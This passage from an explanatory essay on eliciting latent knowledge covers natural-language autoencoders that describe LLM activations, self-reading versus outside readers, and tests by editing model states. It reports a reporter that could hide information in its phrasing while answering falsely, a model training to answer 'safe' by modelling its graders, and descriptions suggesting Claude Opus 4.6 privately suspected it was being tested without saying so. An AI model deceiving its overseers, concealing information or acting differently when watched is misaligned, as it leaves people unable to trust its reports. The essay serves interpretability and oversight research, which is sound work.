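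Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a reader without any known answers. One copy of the target model turns an activation $h$ into a written description $z$, and another, $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

$$\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

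so a description earns its reward by preserving information about the state. The trained systems account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Contestants for the 2022 prizes had similarly proposed rewarding a reporter if a second AI could use its answers to guess the predictor's activations. The Alignment Research Center objected that a reporter could encode the information in its choice of phrasing while saying something false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their objective forces the descriptions to mean what they appear to mean. They keep the text readable by starting from ordinary summaries and penalizing drift from normal language, but the descriptions still contain false details. For a text about a dynasty, for example, a description may name a king the text never mentions.

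The method has nonetheless revealed something close to latent knowledge. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes thought it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers could not check this directly, because nobody can observe what the model believes, so they checked whether the signs appeared more often where one would expect them. The signs were more common in test conversations than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

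The researchers also tested a description by intervening on the model. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its state suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". They changed the description to fit "mouse", rebuilt the activation from both versions and pushed the model along the difference. The model changed its rhyme to match in about half of attempts. This check doesn't require a grader to say what the model knows, because researchers can use the description to predict what the model will do. In the vault, they could edit "a picture is covering the camera" and see whether the predicted footage changed as it should.

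### Which access the problem requires

Privileged access doesn't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Even if the predictor had perfect access to its own knowledge and nobody else had any, developers would still have to train it to answer their questions, and the only grades available would come from people who can't see more than the picture. That training could teach it to answer "safe" based on what it knows about the graders.

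Eliciting latent knowledge doesn't strictly require access that only the model has, since an oracle can read a secret that the model itself denies. There is some evidence that models have an advantage in reading themselves. Karvonen and colleagues mention a finding that models explain their own computations better than a different model does. And when Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues had Ministral read Llama's activations, it got at most 20% right on any kind of question, while a Llama reader got between 41% and 84%. But the Llama reader was a separate copy under the researchers' control. It did better because it represented information internally in the same way as the target, and anyone with the weights can make such a copy. Outsiders without the weights are worse off, and for the strongest models that includes nearly everyone outside the company that built them.

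An outside predictor that never reads the target model's internal state can't be relied on to elicit latent knowledge, even if it has matched the model on every question that people can grade. Another model's activations may not be an adequate substitute, because probes on a model's own activations pick up a little information that other models' activations lack. Eliciting latent knowledge reliably therefore seems to require access to the target's own state, though the reader need not be the target itself.

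The reader must also use that access in a particular way. Hold fixed the footage and everything a person would conclude from it, and let only the predictor's information about the diamond vary. The answer should then follow the diamond:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{the state represents the diamond as gone}&\Rightarrow\text{the report is "gone"}\\ \text{the state represents the diamond as safe}&\Rightarrow\text{the report is "safe"}\end{aligned}$$

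The human simulator fails because its answer doesn't change when the model's knowledge does, and the random-seed reporter fails because its answer changes for unrelated reasons. A probe, a copy of the model or the model itself could avoid both failures. Researchers can test for this by planting secrets in the model or editing its state, but both tests depend on something the researchers already understand. If the thief relies on a property of transistors that no human has discovered, nobody will know which part of the state to edit.
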